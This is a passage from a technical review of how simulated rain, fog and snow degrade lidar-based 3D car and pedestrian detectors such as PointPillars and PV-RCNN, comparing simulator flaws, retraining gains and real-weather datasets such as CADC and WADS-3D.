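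The choice of simulator affected the results more than the choice of detector. Kilic and colleagues also ran the rain test with two other models. Goodin and colleagues' model reduced PointPillars' AP to 13.56, which would make it useless in rain, while Bijelic and colleagues' fog model, adjusted to the attenuation of rain, left it almost unaffected at 74.20. In Goodin and colleagues' rain, PointPillars and PV-RCNN both lost about 61 points, and PV-RCNN's advantage shrank to less than five points.

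### Rain that costs the same at 5 and 500 mm/h

Li and colleagues tested LISA's rain at 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 mm/h. The average loss for cars was 27.1 points at both 5 and 500 mm/h, and stayed between 25 and 28 points at the levels in between, although the three highest levels are extreme and should have made detectors fail badly.

In the other benchmark, Dong and colleagues used LISA to add much lighter rain to KITTI, from 0.2 to 7.29 mm/h. PV-RCNN still lost more points in this rain than in the rain that went up to 500 mm/h (28.9 compared with 25.1, averaged over easy, moderate and hard cars).

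The likely cause is LISA's detection limit, combined with the many zero-intensity points on KITTI's cars. Li and colleagues found that 58.94% of the points on cars have a recorded intensity of zero, compared with 10.01% of those on pedestrians. They suggest that dense rain easily blocks such points, but a point with zero intensity is always below LISA's limit. A program that follows the printed rule therefore removes nearly 60% of the points from the average car even without rain.

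This would explain why the loss appears at the lowest rain rate, and why it is so much larger for cars (26.5 points) than for pedestrians (2.4 points), although pedestrian scores had less room to fall. The size of the loss is also plausible, since detectors found 10–24% fewer obstacles when Pham and colleagues deleted 60% of the lidar points on each one.

The snow results are also consistent with this. Snow lowered car scores by 26.9 points at its lowest level, 0.5 mm/h, almost the same drop as for rain, and by 67.5 points at 50 mm/h. The first 27 points or so look like a fixed loss from running LISA on KITTI, and only the increase beyond that looks like an effect of the snow.

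It doesn't explain why heavier rain adds nothing. By LISA's formulas, a surface 50 metres away has to reflect more than 17% of the light to register in the scan in rain of 5 mm/h, but more than 93% at 500 mm/h, so nearly every car at that distance should disappear in the heavier rain. Either the rain rate had little effect in the software that Li and colleagues ran, or the code differs from the printed algorithm in some other way. They also trained a small network to recognise real snow and fog in scans, but found the effects of rain too subtle for such a classifier. It would be strange if the same rain, accurately simulated, reduced a detector's AP by a quarter.

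Zero intensities have the opposite effect in Hahner and colleagues' fog simulation, where the echoes from the target and the fog both depend on the recorded intensity. If that intensity is zero, both echoes are zero and the point stays where it was, however thick the fog is. The simulation would therefore leave most of the points on a KITTI car unchanged. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the densest fog, with an α of 0.1 and a visibility of about 30 metres, lowered detection scores for cars by only 4.9 points. Light rain lowered them by more than five times as much, although fog that dense would impair any real lidar more than light rain would.

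If this is right, fog should hurt the detection of pedestrians more than that of cars, because few of the pedestrians' points have zero intensity. It did, with scores falling by 6.3 points for pedestrians and 1.9 for cars. The difference was much larger on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, where fog lowered PV-RCNN's AP from 84.39 to 79.47 for cars and from 54.49 to 0.67 for pedestrians.

Fog alone can't explain that last number. It is an average over five fog densities, so the AP for pedestrians can't have been above 3.4 even in the lightest fog, where visibility is 600 metres and most of the echo from a nearby pedestrian remains. One possible cause is rounding. KITTI stores intensities between 0 and 1, while Hahner and colleagues' simulator uses a scale from 0 to 255. If a program rounds the weakened echo to a whole number without converting the scale, most of KITTI's values become zero, and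 even a tiny fog echo is stronger than the echo from the object. Pedestrians would then disappear in even the lightest fog, while the points on cars that already had zero intensity would stay in place.

A tester can check for both problems in an afternoon by counting the zero-intensity points on cars and pedestrians, then deleting only those points from clear scans and running the detector. If AP on cars drops by 20 or 30 percentage points, most of the published "rain" losses on KITTI are an artefact, and a metamorphic test using the same simulator will report violations for the same reason.

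### Real fog keeps the order

Hahner and colleagues tested detectors trained in clear weather on real recordings from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. PointPillars' AP for cars of moderate difficulty fell from 74.64 in clear weather to 35.23 in dense fog, and PV-RCNN's fell from 77.05 to 46.00. In their later tests in heavy snow, PointPillars again lost the largest share of its clear-weather score.

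The clear and foggy recordings show different roads, traffic and distances, so the fall can't be attributed to fog alone. Some of it may be due to harder scenes. The comparison between detectors is fairer because both processed the same scenes.

The following table shows the share of their accuracy on clean data that PointPillars and PV-RCNN lost in each test. The scores from Kong and colleagues are mAP, and the others are AP for cars at moderate difficulty.

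| Test | PointPillars | PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, Kilic and colleagues | 61% | 29% |
| Snow, Kilic and colleagues | 60% | 29% |
| Moderate fog, Kilic and colleagues | 62% | 46% |
| Strong fog, Kilic and colleagues | 69% | 61% |
| Rain, Dong and colleagues | 54% | 39% |
| Snow, Dong and colleagues | 53% | 38% |
| Fog, Dong and colleagues | 18% | 6% |
| Snow, Kong and colleagues | 46% | 28% |
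| Fog, Kong and colleagues | 31% | 23% |
| Real dense fog, Hahner and colleagues | 53% | 40% |

The two detectors rank in the same order in all ten rows, even though the simulators have different flaws, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of one simulator. But the comparison covers only two detectors and doesn't establish a difference between pillar and hybrid detectors in general. PointPillars also doesn't always come last. On Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C, 3DSSD lost 67% of its AP in rain, 66% in snow and 43% in fog, more than PointPillars in each.

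### Empty pillars, averaged voxels and sampled points

Kilic and colleagues attribute the weakness of PointPillars to its use of vertical columns, or pillars. If rain removes all the points in a pillar, the detector loses all information about that patch of ground, and if rain removes only some, the pillar's features get worse. They argue that detectors that use points, or both points and voxels, lose less information. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by changing the pillars while keeping the rest of the detector the same.

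Simpler corruptions make it easier to see what hurts each design. The next table shows how many AP points the six lidar detectors lost on Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C under three corruptions: deleting 6–30% of all lidar points at random, moving up to 2% of them by several metres (their version of crosstalk), and shifting every point by a few centimetres with Gaussian noise.

| Detector | Type | Random points deleted | A few points moved far | Every point shifted |
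|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillar | 1.9 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| SECOND | Voxel | 1.4 | 1.4 | 16.7 |
| Part-A² | Voxel | 1.9 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| PV-RCNN | Hybrid | 1.6 | 2.1 | 19.3 |
| PointRCNN | Point-based | 0.2 | 9.0 | 19.4 |
| 3DSSD | Point-based | 2.4 | 33.5 | 20.9 |

Missing points hardly affected PointPillars here, and no more than they affected Part-A². Stray points harmed it far more. This fits its design, in which one bad point can change the features of a whole pillar.

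A random loss of up to 30% leaves points in most pillars, so it isn't a severe test of the empty-pillar explanation. Kong and colleagues deleted more points. When they removed 16 to 48 of the 64 beams, PointPillars kept 78% of its mAP, about the same as SECOND and PV-RCNN. When they also removed half of the remaining points, PointPillars kept 56%, while SECOND kept 70% and PointRCNN 78%. Empty pillars may therefore matter once a scan is very sparse.

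Comparing versions of CenterPoint comes closer to a controlled experiment. Kong and colleagues tested three on nuScenes. Judging by their labels, one uses pillars and the other two use coarser and finer voxels. When beams were missing, the pillar version kept 76% of its score and the voxel versions kept 69% and 72%. On scans thinned to imitate a cheaper sensor, the pillar version kept 56% and the voxel versions about 47%. These results are the opposite of what the empty-pillar explanation predicts. On KITTI, the baseline CenterPoint also appears to use pillars, and it kept 71% of its mAP in snow, compared with 54% for PointPillars. If so, pillars alone can't explain why PointPillars did so badly in snow.

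In LISA's weather, however, missing points do seem to be the main problem. Li and colleagues ran a filter that removes isolated points before detection. When they scattered random points through the scene, the filter reduced the AP loss from 3.3 to 2.4 points, so it can remove clutter. But it increased the loss from 45.6 to 47.8 points in snow and from 26.5 to 32.0 in rain. The filter also deletes some real points, which lowers AP by a few points in almost every test. Still, if false echoes had caused most of the damage in snow, removing them should have restored some accuracy.

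Li and colleagues offer a different explanation for why voxel detectors did better than PointRCNN in most of their tests. A voxel groups neighbouring points, which averages out small random errors and hides the absence of a few points. PointPillars lost little when every point shifted, which gives this explanation some support. A pillar also has no upper or lower neighbours, so an error in height can't push a point into the wrong cell.

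But voxel detectors differ from one another more than this explanation allows. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the points on objects, BtcDet, a voxel detector, lost 17.1 points, almost as many as the 17.6 lost by PointRCNN, which doesn't use voxels. VoTr-SSD, a voxel detector that uses attention to relate distant voxels, lost only 4.7.

Kong and colleagues changed the cell size of one detector and kept the rest the same. If averaging protected a detector, larger cells should help against small shifts. For detection, smaller cells gave better results under every corruption they tried. But for the related task of labelling each point, larger cells helped against small shifts, so the averaging argument may hold there. They measured relative error, which also improves when clean accuracy improves, and smaller cells usually raise clean accuracy. The experiment therefore counts against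 the averaging explanation, but it doesn't prove that small cells make a detector more robust.

Point-based detectors sample a subset of the points in a scan and collect information from the neighbourhood of each sampled point. Kong and colleagues suspect that this prepares them for scans with missing points but leaves them exposed to shifts and outliers. The table above is consistent with both suggestions, since PointRCNN lost little accuracy when points were deleted at random, while 3DSSD's accuracy fell sharply when a few points were moved far away. 3DSSD selects some of its points because they are far from those it has already chosen, so it is likely to pick a stray point in empty space.

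None of these studies tested this by changing only the detector's sampling rule. A fairly easy experiment would be to replace 3DSSD's rule with random sampling and see whether the 33-point loss shrinks. The closest existing comparison is between PV-RCNN and its deformable version, which handle keypoints differently. The deformable version's keypoints are supposed to be better, but it lost more in rain and snow.

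Li and colleagues also found that detectors with a second stage, which refines the boxes from the first, lost slightly more on average than single-stage detectors (11.2 points compared with 10.7). They suggest that bad boxes from the first stage cause errors in the second. VoTr-SSD and VoTr-TSD, which they also tested, allow a much fairer comparison because they share a design and differ mainly in the second stage. The single-stage VoTr-SSD lost 10.4 points and the two-stage VoTr-TSD lost 10.6. VoTr-TSD also scored more than five points higher both before and after the corruptions, so these results give little reason to avoid a second stage.

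Dong and colleagues found no clear difference between voxel and point-based detectors, or between one-stage and two-stage detectors. Their two worst detectors, 3DSSD and PointPillars, were both designed for speed, and the researchers wondered whether this reduces robustness. Two detectors are too few to tell, particularly since they failed in different ways. When every lidar point shifted by a few centimetres, 3DSSD's score fell by 21 points, while PointPillars' score fell the least of all six detectors.

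Of these explanations, only the effect of cell size has been tested by deliberately varying one part of a detector. The CenterPoint and VoTr comparisons are useful but less tightly controlled, and the remaining comparisons are between whole detectors that also differ in training, anchors and networks. A tester who finds that a detector fails in simulated fog therefore has little basis for blaming its pillars or voxels, and would learn more from checking which points the simulation removed from the cars the detector missed.

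## Simulated accuracy losses compared with losses in real weather

Kilic and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and real rain. Using the Waymo dataset, they trained three detectors on clear scans and tested them on clear scenes, real rainy scenes, and clear scenes with simulated rain. They simulated the rain with the same three models as in their KITTI test: LISA, Goodin and colleagues' model, and Bijelic and colleagues' adjusted fog model. The table shows how many AP points each detector lost on vehicles.

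| Detector | Clear AP | Real rain | Bijelic model | LISA | Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.37 | 18.4 | 7.6 | 29.5 | 47.8 |
| Part-A² | 64.09 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 32.3 | 52.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.88 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 28.5 | 52.1 |

On average, the Bijelic model caused about a third of the real loss, LISA 1.6 times and the Goodin model 2.7 times. This supports Kilic and colleagues' view that the Goodin model overestimates rain, but by the same reasoning LISA does too. LISA is clearly the closest to the real loss only for PV-RCNN. For SECOND, LISA and the Bijelic model are off by almost the same amount in opposite directions, and for Part-A² the Bijelic model is closer.

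LISA also reverses the order of the detectors by AP loss. PV-RCNN lost the most AP in real rain but the least in LISA's simulated rain, and Part-A² did the opposite. An engineer who relied on LISA would choose PV-RCNN, which had the highest AP in the simulated rain (35.42), but in real rain PV-RCNN scored 42.17 and Part-A² scored 48.51.

Three detectors can be ranked in six ways, so an exact reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The LISA losses lie within four points of each other, and a second training run might change their order. The much larger gap between PointPillars and PV-RCNN appeared in both simulated and real fog. Simulated weather may therefore be enough to identify a very fragile detector but not to choose between similar ones.

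### Different roads and unknown rain

The real and simulated scans in this experiment show different places, so the accuracy loss measured in real rain also includes the effects of any differences in traffic, distance and labelling between Waymo's clear and rainy scenes.

The scores suggest that such differences exist. Waymo's Level 1 score, used above, leaves out the hardest vehicles, mainly those with five or fewer lidar points, while Level 2 includes them. Including them lowered AP by 12–13% in clear scenes but by only about 1% in real rain, so the rainy scenes must have had very few labelled vehicles of this kind. Perhaps the roads were emptier, or annotators couldn't see distant vehicles in the rain and so didn't label them.

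Simulated scans keep the labels of vehicles that the rain has erased. If annotators missed such vehicles in real rain, even a perfect rain simulator would appear too harsh. The mismatch is indeed larger at Level 2, where Part-A² lost 7.8 points in real rain and 28.5 in LISA's simulated rain.

The experiment also didn't match the simulated rain rates to the real ones. The paper doesn't say how hard it was raining in the Waymo recordings. The simulated rates probably averaged 20 mm/h, because the paper uses an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05, and that parameter is usually the inverse of the mean. If 0.05 were the mean itself, there would be practically no rain, and LISA and the Goodin model, which share a detection limit, would produce similar scans. But their accuracy losses differ by about 20 points.

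The simulated rain averaged 20 mm/h, and about 70% of the simulated scans had more than 7.29 mm/h, the heaviest level in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Lighter rain might have brought LISA's simulated loss closer to the real one, but that is far from certain, since LISA's detection limit seemed to matter more than the rain rate on KITTI.

Compared with the loss in real rain on another dataset, however, LISA's rain on Waymo looks too mild. In *WILD SAM*, Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026) trained detectors on summer drives from MSU-4S, a dataset recorded by Michigan State University, and tested them on its rainy and snowy drives. In real rain, the AP of PV-RCNN++ for cars fell from 65.29 to 20.93, a loss of 44 points.

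Rain is unlikely to explain the whole 44 points. The same detector lost 94% of its AP for bicycles but only 33% for pedestrians, although both are small targets. The summer and rainy drives probably differ in other ways, such as how many bicycles they contain and where they are. Comparing snowy and clear datasets can be even more misleading. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) reports that cars in *WADS-3D*, a set of scans from snowy roads, have more lidar points on average than cars in clear-weather KITTI. Snow does not add points to cars, so other differences between the datasets probably explain this result.

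### Training on simulated weather

Training on simulated weather usually improves detection in real weather only slightly, though researchers often treat the improvement as indirect evidence that a simulator is realistic. Hahner and colleagues trained PV-RCNN with their simulated fog and raised its AP for cars in real dense fog from 46.00 to 47.38. The detector had scored 77.05 in clear weather, so the training recovered about 4% of the difference. The other four detectors they tested gained between 1.0 and 4.6 points in dense fog. In light fog, two of the five got slightly worse.

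Hahner and colleagues added simulated snow and wet roads to the training data, which raised PV-RCNN's AP in real heavy snowfall from 39.69 to 41.79. All seven detectors improved by 0.5 to 2.1 points, averaged over three training runs. When they used snow simulated with LISA instead, five detectors did worse than with no simulated snow, one improved and one stayed the same.

Training with a good simulator may still bring only a small gain, because no training can recover a car that fog has removed from the scan. The rain results by Kilic and colleagues show that a large gain doesn't prove that a simulator is good. The next table gives the change in AP in real rain after training with each simulator.

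| Detector | AP before | Bijelic model | LISA | Goodin model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 39.97 | +2.2 | +5.7 | −2.3 |
| Part-A² | 48.51 | −4.5 | +2.3 | −14.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 42.17 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.5 |

The Goodin model, which exaggerates rain the most, gave PV-RCNN its largest gain in AP but lowered Part-A²'s AP by 14 points. The change in AP therefore doesn't measure realism, because it would rank the same simulated rain as most realistic for one detector and least realistic for the other. LISA did better overall, since it was the only model that raised AP for all three detectors.

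PV-RCNN's gain from the Goodin model also depends on the metric. On Waymo's second score, which takes into account whether the detector got a vehicle's heading right, PV-RCNN gained 2.1 points from the Goodin model and 2.5 from LISA. This is plausible because the Goodin model adds about a metre of range noise to distant cars, which could train a detector to find a car in a blurred cluster of points but not to determine which way the car is facing.

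Training with LISA's simulated snow has produced contradictory results even with the same detector. Hahner and colleagues found that it lowered the AP of Voxel R-CNN for cars in heavy snowfall from 39.47 to 39.06. Khatounabadi and colleagues found that it raised the AP from 21.02 to 23.90 on MSU-4S, and raised mAP over cars, pedestrians and bicycles by 7.6 points. But Hahner and colleagues altered one training scan in ten, while Khatounabadi and colleagues added a simulated copy of every scan, with its own set of pasted-in objects. Some of their gain may come from the additional training examples, and a fair control would add unaltered copies instead.

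The simulated snowfall rate made little difference to accuracy on MSU-4S. Voxel R-CNN's mAP was 31.97 at 5 mm/h, 32.53 at 10 mm/h and 30.59 at 20 mm/h. Adding LISA's simulated rain to the training data lowered the mAP of PV-RCNN++ in real rain by 1.2 points.

The simulated weather didn't have to match the real weather to help, either. Khatounabadi and colleagues also trained detectors on a combination of simulated weather and real bad-weather scans, which they labelled automatically. In real rain, the combination with simulated snow raised Voxel R-CNN's AP for cars by 4.4 points, and the one with simulated rain by only 1.8. PV-RCNN++ showed the same pattern. Because simulated snow helped more in rain than simulated rain did, these gains are weak evidence that either simulation is accurate.

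One retraining experiment isolates the effect of unrealistic intensities in simulated snow. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* used scans from a virtual city with LISA-style snow and varied only their intensities, which were either calculated from physics or generated by a neural network that imitated real snowy recordings. PV-RCNN, trained on 2,000 real snowy scans, had an AP of 29.58 for cars. Adding 2,000 simulated scans raised it to 30.35 with calculated intensities and to 37.73 with learned ones. Training on 4,000 real scans gave 45.18.

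So realistic intensities can matter a great deal, at least for training. But the network was trained on the same Canadian dataset that supplied the test scans, and it may have copied the sensor's intensity scale more than the effect of snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) has a useful additional control that compares generated snow with ordinary clear scans. When mixed with real snowy scans, the generated snow gave better results than the clear scans for every class of object.

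### Moving the whole scan by a metre

If unrealistic changes to the training data help as much as simulated weather, the improvement can't be evidence that the simulation is realistic. Teufel, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2023), from the University of Tübingen group that developed the ray-traced rain and snow models, tested this in *Enhancing Robustness of LiDAR-Based Perception in Adverse Weather using Point Cloud Augmentations*. They trained Voxel R-CNN on clear scans with one type of change at a time, then tested it on real weather from Seeing Through Fog (STF). The table shows AP for cars of moderate difficulty.

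| Change to the training scans | Clear | Dense fog | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.74 | 11.37 | 19.97 | 17.67 |
| Detector's standard mix of changes | 32.32 | 16.89 | 28.26 | 23.93 |
| Random points deleted | 28.65 | 13.71 | 26.33 | 19.97 |
| Whole scan shifted | 34.34 | 17.57 | 31.61 | 28.80 |
| Simulated fog | 32.13 | 20.89 | 29.43 | 26.84 |
| Simulated snow | 28.58 | 16.24 | 26.59 | 25.81 |
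| Simulated rain | 24.28 | 9.44 | 21.18 | 14.56 |

Shifting the whole scan together with its labelled boxes does not simulate weather, but the best version of it beat every weather simulation in clear weather, snow and rain. That version used random shifts with a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres along each axis. Simulated rain made the detector worse in real rain, and simulated fog helped more in real snow than simulated snow did.

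Dense fog is the exception. In it, training with simulated fog scored 3.3 points more than training with shifted scans, and the difference is clearer as a share of clear-weather AP. Between clear weather and dense fog, the detector lost 50% of its AP with unchanged training scans, 49% with shifted scans and 35% with simulated fog. The shift had therefore made it a better detector in general but no less sensitive to fog. The smaller loss with simulated fog is decent evidence that the simulation resembles real dense fog in some way that affects the detector.

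The other columns are harder to interpret because the rain set has only 118 scans and the researchers chose the settings for each change by testing on the bad-weather recordings. They tuned each weather simulation on its own type of weather and the other changes on light fog. This difference should have favoured the simulations, which makes the success of the shift more striking.

The study also helps explain why published gains differ so much. Simulated fog raised AP in snow by 9.5 points compared with no changes, but by only 1.2 points compared with the detector's standard mix. Hahner and colleagues started from a standard mix, so their detectors already had most of the easy improvement.

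### Clear and snowy drives on the same roads

A better comparison needs real recordings that differ in little except the weather. To build *CADC+*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (*How Hard is Snow?*, 2025) started with 74 snowy drives from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), recorded in and around Waterloo, Ontario. They then searched more than 400 clear drives by the same vehicle for matching routes. The clear drives also date from winter, some only a day before or after a snowy one.

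The other road users differ between the two drives in each pair, and 21 of the snowy drives had no close match. For those, the researchers picked a similar place, such as another car park, or a scene with similar road users. But the number of lidar points per car has almost the same distribution in both halves, so the comparison is much fairer than one between unrelated datasets.

Tang and colleagues trained VoxelNeXt, a voxel detector, on each half separately and tested each trained detector on both halves. They also removed the snowflakes from the snowy scans with either a statistical filter or a neural network, and trained detectors on the cleaned scans. The scores are Level 1 AP for cars.

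| Training scans | Tested in clear weather | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 73.51 | 64.16 |
| Snowy | 69.16 | 67.39 |
| Snowy, cleaned by a filter | 66.80 | 62.98 |
| Snowy, cleaned by a neural network | 68.82 | 64.88 |

A detector trained in clear weather lost 9.4 points of AP in snow, a 13% drop. Training on real snow recovered only 3.2 of those points, about a third of the loss. The 2.1 points that PV-RCNN gained from simulated snow look more substantial beside that figure, though the comparison is rough because the detectors and datasets differ.

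The 13% is also far below the losses in simulated snow. PV-RCNN lost 28–38% of its AP in the three KITTI tests with simulated snow, and PointPillars lost 46–60%. In real heavy snowfall on STF, PV-RCNN lost 13% and PointPillars lost 19%, so the simulated losses are two to three times as large. The other five detectors that Hahner and colleagues tested lost 12–15% in the real snowfall.

Some of this difference may come from how heavily it snowed. Tang and colleagues describe STF's snowfall as lighter than CADC's, and nobody matched the simulated snowfall rates to either dataset. VoxelNeXt also combined five consecutive scans, which gave it more points on each car and could have made it less sensitive to snow. But the real losses are similar across two datasets with different sensors, detectors and amounts of snow, and none of the three simulations produces losses close to them. The simulated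 tests on KITTI are probably too harsh, at least at the severities used in the benchmarks.

The real loss also depends on how well the detector is trained. When Tang and colleagues also trained the clear-weather detector on automatically labelled clear scans, its loss in the same snow shrank from 9.4 points to 6.6. A simulator that reproduces one detector's loss exactly could therefore be wrong for another version of the same detector.

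A good way to test simulated snow would be the one used for snow removal, which is to train a detector on the altered scans and score it on real ones. If the cleaned scans were realistic, a detector trained on them should have scored about 73.5 in clear weather. Deleting the snowflakes doesn't restore the points they hid, and with the better cleaning method the detector scored 68.8, close to the one trained on ordinary snowy scans.

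In the same way, a detector trained on *CADC+*'s clear scans with simulated snow should behave like the one trained on real snow and score about 69 in clear weather and 67 in snow. A general benefit, like that of shifting the whole scan, would tend to raise both scores. Tang and colleagues didn't run this test. They say that existing simulators were not directly compatible with their lidar and would need careful fitting, and that the simulators also leave out snow that has settled on roads and cars.

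Strictly aligned pairs of clear and bad-weather scans are still expensive to collect, so Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) used LISA to make theirs in *Weather-Robust LiDAR Perception*. They trained a network to turn LISA's degraded scans back into clear ones and found that it improved detection in real rain, fog and snow. LISA's simulated effects must have something in common with those of real weather, but this evidence is indirect and has the same weakness as evidence from retraining.

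### Weather chambers

In a weather chamber, researchers can scan a scene in clear air and again in fog or rain without moving any objects, which gives them a true pair of scans. *LiSnowNet* (2022) describes a chamber dataset by Heinzler and colleagues in which every point is labeled as clear, rain or fog. With these labels, a tester can count false points directly instead of guessing which ones came from droplets.

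A fog chamber's length limits the distances at which it can test a fog model. The chamber used for the model by Bijelic and colleagues was 30 metres long. In light fog, an object at the far end still returns most of its clear-weather echo, so any reasonable model should keep most of its points. The cars that detectors lose in light fog are usually much farther away, so a chamber is better suited to testing a fog model in dense fog.

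Artificial rain may also be a poor substitute for natural rain, because water from a nozzle may not have the same drop sizes or fall speeds, which determine both the attenuation and the number of false points. Kilic and colleagues argue that a rigorous comparison needs scans of the same objects in the same positions in real rain and in clear weather, and they knew of no public dataset that had both.

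The two conflicting fits of Teufel, Volk and colleagues' fog model show that, even with good chamber recordings, researchers can't tell which simulation is right unless they agree on what to compare. For a tester, the number of points left on the car matters more than how closely the whole scan resembles a real one.

### Comparing individual points and cars

A convincing outdoor validation could be fairly simple. A vehicle with a lidar parks opposite a row of parked cars, at distances up to about 80 metres, and records them before, during and after fog or a rain shower. Instruments beside it measure the visibility in fog, or the rain rate and drop sizes in a shower. The researchers then apply the simulator to the clear-weather recording at the measured severity and compare the output with the recording made in real fog or rain.

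The first step should be to count how many lidar points remain on each car, separately for bright and dark surfaces. Comparing a white car with a black car beside it would show whether both disappear at the same fog density, as in the fog model by Hahner and colleagues, or the black one disappears first, as in LISA.

The next step is to count the false points at each distance. At a visibility of 150 metres, the model by Bijelic and colleagues puts them 35 metres away and the one by Hahner and colleagues puts them mostly within 10 metres, so a few scans should be enough to tell the models apart. For snow, researchers could make this count without a paired recording by using *Snowy Scenes*, a dataset from Finland. It has more than 5,000 annotated lidar scans of real snowy conditions, with labels for individual points as well as boxes (Aksoy, 2026, *Release of Snowy Scenes*).

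Intensity can show whether the air or the surface causes a loss. If a simulator's attenuation is correct, the intensities of the same surface in rain and in clear air should follow

ln(i_rain / i_clear) = ln k − 2αR

where k is the change in the surface's own reflectance, for example because it is wet. Plotted against distance for similar surfaces, the measurements form a straight line. Its slope gives α, and its value at zero distance gives k. In rain of 10 mm/h, the 1985 formula predicts that moving a target from 20 to 60 metres lowers this ratio by 11%, while Goodin and colleagues' formula predicts 96%. Even a crude measurement could decide between them. It does need a sensor whose intensity is proportional to the received power at any given distance, which rules out an HDL-64E that keeps adjusting its gain.

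Finally, the researchers should run the detector on both versions and compare which cars it misses, because AP losses can be equal even when the missed cars differ. Suppose the detector finds 100 cars in clear air, then loses 30 in real fog and 30 in simulated fog. If the 30 lost in simulated fog were a random sample of the 100, only about 9 of them would also be lost in real fog. A metamorphic test would then raise about 21 false alarms and miss about 21 cars that the detector loses in real fog.

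Any fog hides far cars before near ones, so distance alone would increase the overlap between the cars lost in simulated fog and those lost in real fog. The comparison should therefore use cars at similar distances. It also needs a realistic upper limit, because fog drifts and two real recordings a minute apart won't match exactly. If each recording loses 30 cars and 24 of them are the same, a simulator that gets 22 right is about as accurate as can reasonably be expected.

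## Physical effects the weather models leave out

The snow models described so far add flakes to the air and at most brighten the surfaces behind them. They leave out the snow that settles on cars. Yiming Yang and Jeremy Bos argue in *Beyond the Snowflakes* that settled snow can affect detection more than falling flakes do. They tested five detectors on two sets of winter recordings, and all five scored higher as the snow got heavier.

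### Higher scores in heavier snow

The first set, WADS-3D, comes from Michigan's Upper Peninsula and has 4,100 frames with 30,104 labelled cars, recorded with a 64-beam Ouster lidar. The second, CADC, has 7,000 frames from a 32-beam sensor. Yang and Bos tested SECOND, Voxel R-CNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A². On WADS-3D, they used versions trained on clear KITTI scans. For CADC, they fine-tuned the detectors on half the frames after filtering out the snowflakes, then tested them on the other half with the snowflakes left in.

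They measured snowfall by counting the flakes in each frame with two filters. The first, from *DSOR*, finds isolated points, and the second keeps only those with low intensity. The counts ranged from 764 to 19,386 on WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 on CADC. They then sorted the frames into bins by flake count, with a similar number of cars in each bin.

AP rose with the flake count on both datasets, though less steadily on CADC. Removing the flakes before detection raised AP by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D and hardly at all on CADC. Falling snow therefore lowered AP somewhat on WADS-3D, consistent with the assumption built into the simulators. But AP still rose with the flake count after filtering, so something other than the flakes must have made the cars in the snowier frames easier to detect.

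The most likely candidate is the number of lidar points on each car, which rose with snowfall on both datasets (r = 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC). In a statistical model predicting which cars the detectors found on WADS-3D, a car's point count and distance together accounted for 40–50% of the weight, and snowfall accounted for less than 3%. On CADC, point count alone accounted for about 55%.

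The correlations and their p-values are less impressive than they look because they are calculated from 10 bin averages for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC, rather than thousands of individual cars. Averaging hides most of the variation between cars. The frames are also not independent, since the 4,100 in WADS-3D come from 2,050 scans, each rotated to give two forward views.

### Snow on the car, flakes in the box or a different street

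In *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), a controlled study comparing clean and snow-covered cars using four lidars, Yang and Bos found that snow increased both the number of points and their intensity. They think snow adds points because it makes the car bigger and because its bright, matt surface scatters light in all directions, whereas the shiny paint it covers can deflect a laser pulse away from the sensor.

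The change in reflectance probably matters more than the change in size. Ten centimetres of snow on the roof makes a 1.5-metre-high car only 7% taller. But a dark door that reflects too little light to register at 60 metres may return dozens of points once snow covers it, and so may a window that would otherwise let the laser through. On CADC, the average intensity of the cars also rose with snowfall (r = 0.69), which fits this explanation.

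Some of the extra points may be snowflakes. If a flake is just in front of a door, the lidar may not be able to separate the two, and the label's box would then include the flake. This can't add many points if the sensor reports one return per beam, because the flake usually replaces a point on the door. The trend also remained after the flakes were filtered out, but this evidence is limited because the filter may miss snow close to a car. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* that the DSOR filter worked badly on road spray, which forms scattered clusters farther from the sensor. The original WADS dataset labels individual points as falling snow, so someone could check by counting the labelled flakes inside the boxes.

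Differences between scenes are harder to rule out. Yang and Bos rule out distance on WADS-3D because its correlation with snowfall was only −0.28 and not significant. But with 10 bins, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.77 to +0.42. Cars that are 10% closer have 23% more points, so a small change in distance could explain much of the effect. For CADC, the paper doesn't report the correlation between snowfall and distance. Heavy snow might also coincide with particular streets or with more parked cars.

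Snow cover on a car depends on how long it has been snowing and whether the car has moved, as well as on how many flakes are in the air at that moment. If snow cover explains the trend, the extra points should appear mostly on parked cars and dark cars when cars at the same distance are compared. Nobody seems to have checked this on either dataset. Given the controlled study, the effect is likely real, but it may not be large enough in traffic to explain the whole trend.

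### When more snow helps

When a tester adds simulated snow to one fixed scan, a reasonable rule of thumb is that more snow never helps detection. The cars, their distances and their surfaces stay the same, and the extra flakes can only hide or move points. Under this rule, a car detected only at the higher of two snowfall rates counts as an error.

Testers comparing real recordings cannot assume that average precision (AP) falls as snowfall increases. On CADC, Tang and colleagues' detector scored lower in snow than in clear weather, but among the snowy drives, its scores rose with the flake count. A tester who expected AP to fall could blame the simulator or the detector for an effect of snow-covered cars.

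A simulator that added snow to the cars would need a different relation, such as "the detector should still find the car, and its box may grow by the depth of the snow". Leaving out the snow probably makes some tests too harsh, because a clean dark car returns fewer points than a snow-covered one. It may also make some tests too easy, because a car under deep snow looks less like the cars in the training data. Yang and Bos tested only cars, so snow cover may not help detectors find pedestrians or cyclists.

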